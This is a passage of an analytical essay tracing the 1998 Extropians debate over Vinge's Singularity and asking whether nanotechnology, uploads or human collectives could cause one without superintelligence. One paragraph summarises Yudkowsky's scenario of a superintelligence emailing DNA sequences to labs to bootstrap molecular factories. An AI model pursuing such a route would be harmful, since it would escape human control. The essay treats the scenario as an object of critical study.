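I don't think we have to settle the question of identity to see what remains of Unpredictability. Vinge had already granted Lorrey that enhanced people might cope, and in 2008 he said that our inability to understand superhumans "may be a moot point" if we become smarter on the way. The remaining claim is about people who stay as they are, including everyone who has to make plans before any enhancement exists. But if a slow transition allowed most people to be enhanced, hardly anyone would ever face a world they couldn't understand.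 Superintelligence would then produce a Singularity in this sense only if it arrived faster than people could change.

### The comparison with religion

Several commenters thought that belief in the Singularity resembled religion. Max More wrote that the idea combined technological excitement with Christian hopes of an apocalypse and a new age. David Brin placed it in a tradition he called "techno-transcendentalism", the hope of reaching a higher state through knowledge and skill. He also put Marxism, Freudianism, eugenics, and the enthusiasm for nuclear power in the 1950s and for space colonies in the 1970s in this tradition. He thought people with such dreams often had contempt for the society around them. Broderick regretted that Vinge's dates for the Singularity were so close to those of people waiting for the Last Judgement.

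If people are strongly attracted to stories of this form, many of them would believe in a Singularity whether or not one was coming, so their enthusiasm is poor evidence. Vinge agreed, and suspected that he had come to the subject because he hoped logic and technology would lead to conclusions that met some inner need. He felt "great emotional resonance" with Yudkowsky's comment that the Singularity was both good and inevitable, and took this as a warning. He recognised that combination from many successful ideologies, true or not.

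But the comparison can't show that the prediction is false. Nuclear power failed to become too cheap to meter because of what the plants cost to build and run, and people's hopes for it made no difference. Vinge replied that things are sometimes both good and inevitable, and that we have to watch what happens. After listing those failed dreams, Brin still said he believed a singularity was very likely, because the alternative was "simply too awful to accept". He feared that weapons of mass destruction would spread faster than wisdom. That fear is a good reason to hope for a wiser society, but it isn't evidence that one is coming.

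Sandberg complained about how the belief affects those who hold it, saying that they use unpredictability to end a discussion as others use the will of God. The complaint applies more strongly to Unpredictability than to the other claims, because someone who thinks that nothing can be known has no reason to look for mistakes in the idea. Hanson reported that many of Vinge's fans regularly rebuked people for trying to analyse the world after the Singularity, and he asked Vinge to rebuke the fans. Vinge did not, but he gave a good reason to ignore them. He wrote that he enjoyed speculating about superhumans, and that if the transition was slow, such speculation would be "a matter of life and death".

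## Could anything other than superintelligence produce a Singularity?

The arguments about speed and understanding are mostly about what would follow if a superhuman mind existed. Whether a Singularity requires superintelligence depends on whether the same break could happen without such a mind.

The answer depends partly on the definition of the Singularity. Vinge defined it by superhuman intelligence, and he told Sandberg that he used the word for only one form of progress and its consequences. David Brin used it more broadly. He hoped humanity would reach "some form of 'singularity'", or at least shift to a higher and more knowledgeable society, and Vinge answered that his own notion was limited. People might bring about Brin's version with better schools and wiser governments. Nobody can prove either definition wrong, but anyone who defines the Singularity by its effects, as very fast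 or unpredictable change, still has to explain what could cause them.

### Nanotechnology without superintelligence

In his comment for the 1998 exchange, Bostrom named superintelligence and nanotechnology as the two most important future technologies, and imagined having each without the other. He thought nanotechnology alone would not bring a Singularity, because people would still have to design whatever it built, and several years would pass before it made most things. Vinge agreed, and expected nanotechnology alone to lead to something like Stent's golden age.

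Faster design can save more time than faster factory building. Suppose a new product takes four years: two to design, one to test and one to build the factory. Nanotechnology would remove the year of factory building, while designers who think a thousand times faster would finish their two years of work in less than a day.

| | Design | Testing | Factory | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 2 years | 1 year | 1 year | 4 years |
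| Nanotechnology only | 2 years | 1 year | almost none | 3 years |
| Fast designers only | under a day | 1 year | 1 year | 2 years |
| Both | under a day | 1 year | almost none | 1 year |

Nanotechnology alone shortens the project by only a quarter. Even with faster designers as well, the year of testing remains. Nanotechnology would shorten tests delayed mainly by a lack of parts, but not a ten-year trial of whether a drug prevents heart disease. A mind qualitatively better than ours might need fewer tests, because it could predict more of the results. If so, the quality of the designers would matter as well as their speed.

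Bostrom thought superintelligence without nanotechnology might still produce a Singularity, though not one in which the Earth becomes a giant computer within a few days. He therefore gave superintelligence a larger role than nanotechnology. But he expected either technology to lead to the other fairly soon.

Yudkowsky later described how a superintelligence might get nanotechnology without first building factories. It would work out how proteins fold, email DNA sequences to commercial laboratories, some of which deliver within 72 hours, and use the resulting proteins to make molecular factories. By 2020, DeepMind's AlphaFold, a program built only to predict protein structures, could predict most of them, but no molecular factories have followed. This suggests that the later steps are the hard ones, though it doesn't refute the scenario, since a superintelligence could do much more than predict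 structures.

Conversely, Bostrom argued that nanotechnology would make it easy to build computers more powerful than a brain. Programmers could then use neural networks or simulated evolution to produce a mind, perhaps within a few years. If this proved too hard, they might upload people instead. If that also proved too hard, the Singularity would be delayed. *Paths to the Singularity*, a message to another mailing list, likewise expected an assembler (a general-purpose nanotechnological factory) to greatly increase computing power, and to bring on the Singularity that way before it could do so in any other.

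On this view, nanotechnology could lead to a Singularity only indirectly, by helping to produce superhuman minds. But powerful neural networks came first, on ordinary chips, and nobody has built a general assembler.

### Clark's "only one path"

John Clark, a regular on the Extropians list, thought nanotechnology could lead to a Singularity without AI. Hanson had argued that progress in AI depends on many small insights, which take years of reading and experience to accumulate. On 10 September 1998, Clark asked what would happen if people began to discover those insights astronomically faster, even if they needed a billion of them. He added that AI was just one path towards the Singularity, that nanotechnology was another and quantum computers perhaps a third, and that "you only need one path to go somewhere".

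Having several paths to a Singularity improves the odds if each could lead there by itself. Three independent paths with a 30% chance each would give about a 66% chance that at least one succeeds. But if nanotechnology and quantum computers can lead to a Singularity only by helping someone build a superhuman mind, they are part of the superintelligence path and only raise its chance of success.

Clark did not explain how nanotechnology would produce insights. A quantum computer would be much faster at some calculations, but someone would still have to choose the calculations and use the answers. His other arguments in the message were about AI. He thought an AI would change quickly because it could build what it learned into itself, whereas people pass on culture but not changes to their brains. He also imagined "our super fast electronic successors" looking back on the Singularity as slow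 and steady, though it would not seem that way to the people who lived through it or died in it.

A few weeks later, Clark suggested a definition that makes his position easier to understand. A list member had said that the logically possible and the empirically plausible are vastly different. Clark replied that the Singularity might be an era in which that distance "shrinks exponentially with time". This definition doesn't mention minds, so any technology that closed the gap would count. It also doesn't specify a speed, so it would include a gap that halves every century, which hardly anyone would call a Singularity.

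The next day, Hanson replied to Clark's first message, complaining that many people saw big, fast change coming but few agreed on what it was or why they expected it. In another message that day, Hanson told Yudkowsky that he had asked about Vinge's Singularity precisely to avoid "this elephant that becomes all things to all people". Clark's case shows why Hanson was worried. Vinge and Clark seem to disagree about whether nanotechnology could cause a Singularity, partly because they mean different things by the word.

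### Uploads

Uploads are the hardest case to reconcile with the claim that a Singularity requires superintelligence, because they could transform the world without a new kind of mind.

Bostrom presented the case on 8 September 1998 in *Singularity*, a message to the list. He wanted an argument for the Singularity that made no assumptions about how hard it would be to write software that surpasses human intelligence. He expected nanotechnology in the first half of the twenty-first century, and it would let people scan and upload human brains and build computers that could run the uploads very fast. He argued that weak superintelligence would then be enough for a Singularity.

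Bostrom cited a design by Drexler for a mechanical computer the size of a sugar cube, with about a million times the processing power of a human brain. If this hardware is possible, one cube could run one upload a million times faster than a person, or a million uploads at normal speed. A litre of cubes could run about a billion uploads at normal speed, and eight litres could run as many uploads as there are people on Earth. These estimates leave out power, cooling and memory, which might make the real machine much larger.

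In Bostrom's upload scenario, there would be any number of designers, so his objection to nanotechnology as a route to a Singularity would not apply. The designers would think as we do, but they would have the factories to build what they designed.

Hanson did not answer the argument because he believed Vinge had explicitly disavowed it. On 16 September Vinge said he didn't think he had written off Bostrom's scenario, though he joked that Hanson might have a better record of his opinions than he did. He saw "a special virtue" in uploading because it avoids most people's reasons for thinking that machine minds are impossible. In the same message, which Finney and colleagues reprint, he granted that even if engineers did nothing more than run uploads faster, "a form of superhumanity would exist" to the outside world.

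Vinge's remark has two readings, depending on how people use the computers. If they run one upload a million times faster, that mind can do far more than any ordinary person, so it is reasonable to call it weakly superhuman. If they run a million uploads at normal speed, an outsider might see a century of research finished in a few months, but no single upload could do anything that an ordinary person can't.

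The second version is the clearest counterexample to the claim that fast change needs superintelligence. It resembles Hanson's model of machine labour, in which machines that only match human workers make the economy grow about ten times faster. A defender of Vinge has to either deny that this change would be fast enough to count as a Singularity or say that the million uploads together form a superhuman mind.

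Uploads might not stay ordinary for long. In his comment, Hanson expected some of them to speed themselves up and to explore changes to their own minds and faster ways to communicate. He thought the easiest changes might bring spurts of growth. Mitchell Porter mocked such predictions on the list by announcing that he had flipped a coin and discovered a "big win" in intelligence waiting for the first uploads or human-level AIs.

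Immortality might also push them to change. Vinge wrote that he could imagine living a thousand years, or even ten thousand, but that to live a million he would have to become something greater. A mind running a million times faster than ours would live that long in one calendar year, so any pressure to change would come quickly.

A world with uploaded people could easily lead to strong superintelligence. But the rapid change could begin earlier, and superintelligence would then be a result of that change, as it is of self-improvement in Yudkowsky's account. Nobody has uploaded a person, so this argument is still hypothetical.

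### Firms, markets and Metaman

If a million ordinary uploads can form one superhuman mind, a million ordinary people presumably can too. In "Singularity: been there, done that", a message of 13 September 1998, Damien Sullivan argued that people have already formed such a mind.

Sullivan began by comparing rich Western countries to the High Beyond, a region of space in Vinge's novel *A Fire Upon the Deep*. Civilisations there make things that people lower down can't make, even when they understand them. Individuals in the two regions are similar, but physical conditions in the High Beyond allow people to organise better. Sullivan thought rich Western countries had a similar advantage, because widespread literacy, reliable contracts and a working price system let people there form organisations that can carry out projects beyond anyone's understanding.

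Sullivan called the whole system the Great Market, an ocean of human minds that exchange thoughts and desires through language, writing and prices. When threatened in the 1940s, it turned itself into a huge war machine, and its parts later returned to civilian work. In the 1960s, another part of it sent people to the Moon. In Silicon Valley, companies constantly formed, dissolved and recombined, which Sullivan saw as much the same as what people hoped for from posthuman minds that could merge and divide.

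Sullivan thought direct links between brains would enormously change individual life, and perhaps what it means to be human. In society as a whole, he expected training to become cheaper and people to become more honest with one another, but "the type of process would be exactly the same". He also doubted that linked minds would avoid the stupid mistakes that companies make, since individual people often contradict themselves and speak before they think. He concluded that language, money, writing and law had already produced the Singularity, or that we are living in it now.

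The weakness in this argument is that processes of the same type can differ in importance. Letters and telephone calls are both communication, but a stock market that worked by letter could not respond to news within a second. If links between minds became a million times faster, the process might still be of the same type in Sullivan's sense and yet produce results that no existing company could.

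Vinge took the idea of a collective mind seriously. He credited "Greg Stockman" with making that scenario much more plausible to him. He apparently meant Gregory Stock, whose book *Metaman* describes humanity and its technology as a single organism. But Vinge did not say why the listener of 1982, who thought the scenario had already happened, was wrong.

The essay that Vinge attached to his replies for Hanson suggests an answer. He wrote that companies compete mainly through knowledge, and that when one fails, its people can take their knowledge elsewhere. Companies also come in all sizes and can grow, divide or merge. He thought the idea that they are living creatures was, for the moment, only "a whimsy or a legal contrivance", but would become practical when networks contained billions of nodes, many of them superhuman. Large minds might then form to work on a hard problem and afterwards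 break up into "smaller souls", some of only human size.

For Vinge, then, today's companies are a model for the superhuman world but not yet part of it. They lack superhuman parts and fast links between those parts. But Metaman, as he described it, consists largely of ordinary people, and he gave no test for when better technology would turn them into a superhuman creature.

### Does a collective count as one mind?

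Bostrom's 1998 definition of superintelligence excludes companies. It would also exclude a group of uploads that had to confer before answering a question. If such a group transformed the world, it would do so without superintelligence as Bostrom defined it.

Nick Bostrom later changed what he counted as superintelligence. A chapter of his book *Superintelligence* (2014), discussed by an online reading group in *Superintelligence 5*, includes systems that are much faster than a human mind, systems that are better in quality, and collectives of many smaller minds. A collective qualifies only if it vastly outperforms any current thinking system across many general fields. A million well-organised uploads might qualify, but today's companies can't, because they are among the current systems that a collective would have to outperform.

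This definition deals with Sullivan's companies but creates another problem. Any group that made science and industry advance a hundred times faster than they do now would probably count as vastly outperforming every current system. The claim that only superintelligence could cause such an advance would then be true almost by definition, and we could no longer use it to predict what kind of technology to expect. Vinge's argument about complexity had the same problem when well-equipped engineers could count as amplified minds.

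The choice has consequences either way:

- If every productive collective counts, superintelligence has existed for centuries. It may have caused the Industrial Revolution, but its existence is clearly not enough for the sudden break that Vinge expected.
- If only single minds count, a large population of ordinary uploads or human-level machines could cause very fast change without superintelligence.
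- If only collectives far beyond today's count, superintelligence is necessary for very fast change, but mainly because of how the word is defined.

The second choice makes the dispute easiest to test, because observers can compare one machine with one person. It also fits Good's argument, which was about a machine that surpasses any single human at design.

### The three claims

With single minds as the standard, each of Bostrom's three claims gives a different answer.

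Superintelligence requires a superhuman mind by definition, so the only remaining question is whether a very fast human mind counts as one.

Verticality isn't defined in terms of superintelligence, so the question is whether something else could cause it. The answer depends on what "extremely fast" means, which Bostrom did not specify. If an economy that doubles every year or two is fast enough, Hanson's model suggests that machines need only match people at nearly every job. His growth modes suggest that even shorter doubling times are possible without a new kind of mind, but he had no detailed mechanism for them. The known proposals for a change within weeks all rely on machines that think much faster or design better than people. Bostrom's objection to nanotechnology supports the need for such machines, since he thought human designers would be too slow.

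The evidence favours a weaker requirement than Vinge's. Extremely fast progress probably requires minds other than biological humans to do most of the thinking, but many such minds at human level could be enough. This conclusion depends on models and thought experiments, and could be wrong if some kinds of research need insights that no number of ordinary minds would ever have. It would also be wrong if growth sped up dramatically while people still did most of the design work.

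Unpredictability can differ in cause and degree. If it means only that people can't foresee what will happen, it doesn't require superintelligence. Chislenko thought most people already couldn't foresee what would happen. A nuclear war would also make most forecasts wrong. Vinge told Brin that self-destruction seemed quite plausible to him, and that it would explain the apparent absence of alien civilisations better than the Singularity would.

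If a Singularity means a new world that people could not understand even with an explanation, ordinary uploads are unlikely to produce one, because they would begin with human desires and habits of thought. The only serious proposal is a mind that differs from ours in kind. This version therefore probably requires superintelligence in Vinge's strong sense, although Hanson and Sullivan gave reasons to doubt that even this would be sufficient.

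Sullivan also saw that some of the claims could be true while others were false. He imagined human beings dissolving into an "inhuman soup of thinking abilities" while an economist noticed only a modest rise in national income. A novelist, no longer able to write a story about that world, would call it a Singularity, but the economist would have no reason to.

### How the word divided

On 18 September 1998, Yudkowsky made fun of the discussion in a mock chapter of the Bible, in which each man saw the Singularity "as if he himself had invented it". Vinge, a mathematician, saw a breakdown of models, Drexler saw control over matter, and Hanson saw another economic revolution that would happen "at a rapid but knowable pace". Yudkowsky included himself as a cognitive engineer who exalted the Singularity because he loved intelligence.

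Nine years later, Yudkowsky made the same point seriously in a 2007 essay for MIRI, the organisation that grew out of the Singularity Institute. He described three schools of thought and gave each a modest core claim and a strong one.

| School | Core claim | Strong claim | Main advocates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerating Change | Technology feeds on itself, so change will be faster than our past experience suggests | Progress follows smooth curves, so forecasters can date the arrival of AI fairly precisely | Kurzweil |
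| Event Horizon | Technology will soon improve on human intelligence and make the future far stranger than most science fiction | Nobody can predict anything that smarter minds will do | Vinge |
| Intelligence Explosion | Smarter minds can make themselves smarter still | Each improvement leads to more than one other of similar size, until the minds are vastly superhuman | Good, Yudkowsky |

Only the second and third schools require minds that surpass ours; in the first, AI is one of many thresholds on the curve. The schools roughly match Bostrom's three claims. Yudkowsky thought the schools' core claims support one another, while their strong claims tend to conflict. For example, someone who extends Moore's law past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI to make predictions about 2099 contradicts both the Event Horizon, which rules out such predictions, and the Intelligence Explosion, which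 implies that progress will outpace the old curve.

Yudkowsky rejected the old Extropian definition of the Singularity, the time when progress is fastest, because it had no argument, and he thought a thesis should have premises and a conclusion. That is a good standard, but the Singularity Institute's own definition, the creation of smarter-than-human intelligence, doesn't meet it either. It only names an event, and the argument for why that event matters has to come from one of the three schools.

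In 2013, Yudkowsky separated the ideas further, writing that the intelligence explosion is "not the same thesis" as a general economic or technological speed-up, which people by then often called a Singularity. His example of a speed-up was Hanson's economy of uploads, which grows very fast but includes no agent smarter than the smartest human. He also cited Sandberg's complaint that economists and futurists had produced various models of rapid growth but hardly any of an intelligence explosion. The distinction implies that one thing people call a Singularity could happen without superintelligence, and that the growth models provide little evidence about whether superintelligence would follow.

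Yudkowsky still did not require a single machine. He wrote of smarter-than-human "agencies" to include well-coordinated groups, so some of Sullivan's problem remains.

Bostrom moved away from the word "singularity" altogether. At the start of *Superintelligence* he mentioned the sequence of ever faster growth modes but put little weight on it, and he said the book was not about "the miscellaneous notions" that people gather under that name. The wiki of LessWrong, an online forum Yudkowsky founded, still gives the term a range of meanings, from a period of rapid change to the creation of greater-than-human intelligence.

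Researchers in 2025 and 2026 mostly use narrower terms. Chan and colleagues, for example, write about an intelligence explosion, and Cunningham and colleagues about recursive self-improvement. *Three types of intelligence explosion*, from the research organisation Forethought, divides intelligence explosions by how much of the process AI has to improve:

- A software explosion needs only better AI software.
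- An AI-technology explosion also needs better chip designs.
- A full-stack explosion needs faster chip production too.

The software loop will probably be the first that AI can run, and chip production the last.

In this usage, an intelligence explosion is an acceleration of AI progress that can begin before any machine is superhuman. This meaning is closer to Yudkowsky's seed AI than to Good's ultraintelligent machine, although most people who use the term expect superintelligence to result. Researchers discuss takeoff speed separately. For example, the AI researcher Paul Christiano has predicted a slow takeoff while thinking an intelligence explosion very likely.

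Philosophers still use the older word, but define it more carefully. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, David Thorstad adopts a definition from a 2012 collection of essays on the subject. A singularity hypothesis, on this definition, is the claim that growth in a particular quantity will accelerate and that this will cause a discontinuity in human history. A hypothesis about machine intelligence will almost certainly involve superintelligence, but one about the output of the world economy might require only enough human-level machines.
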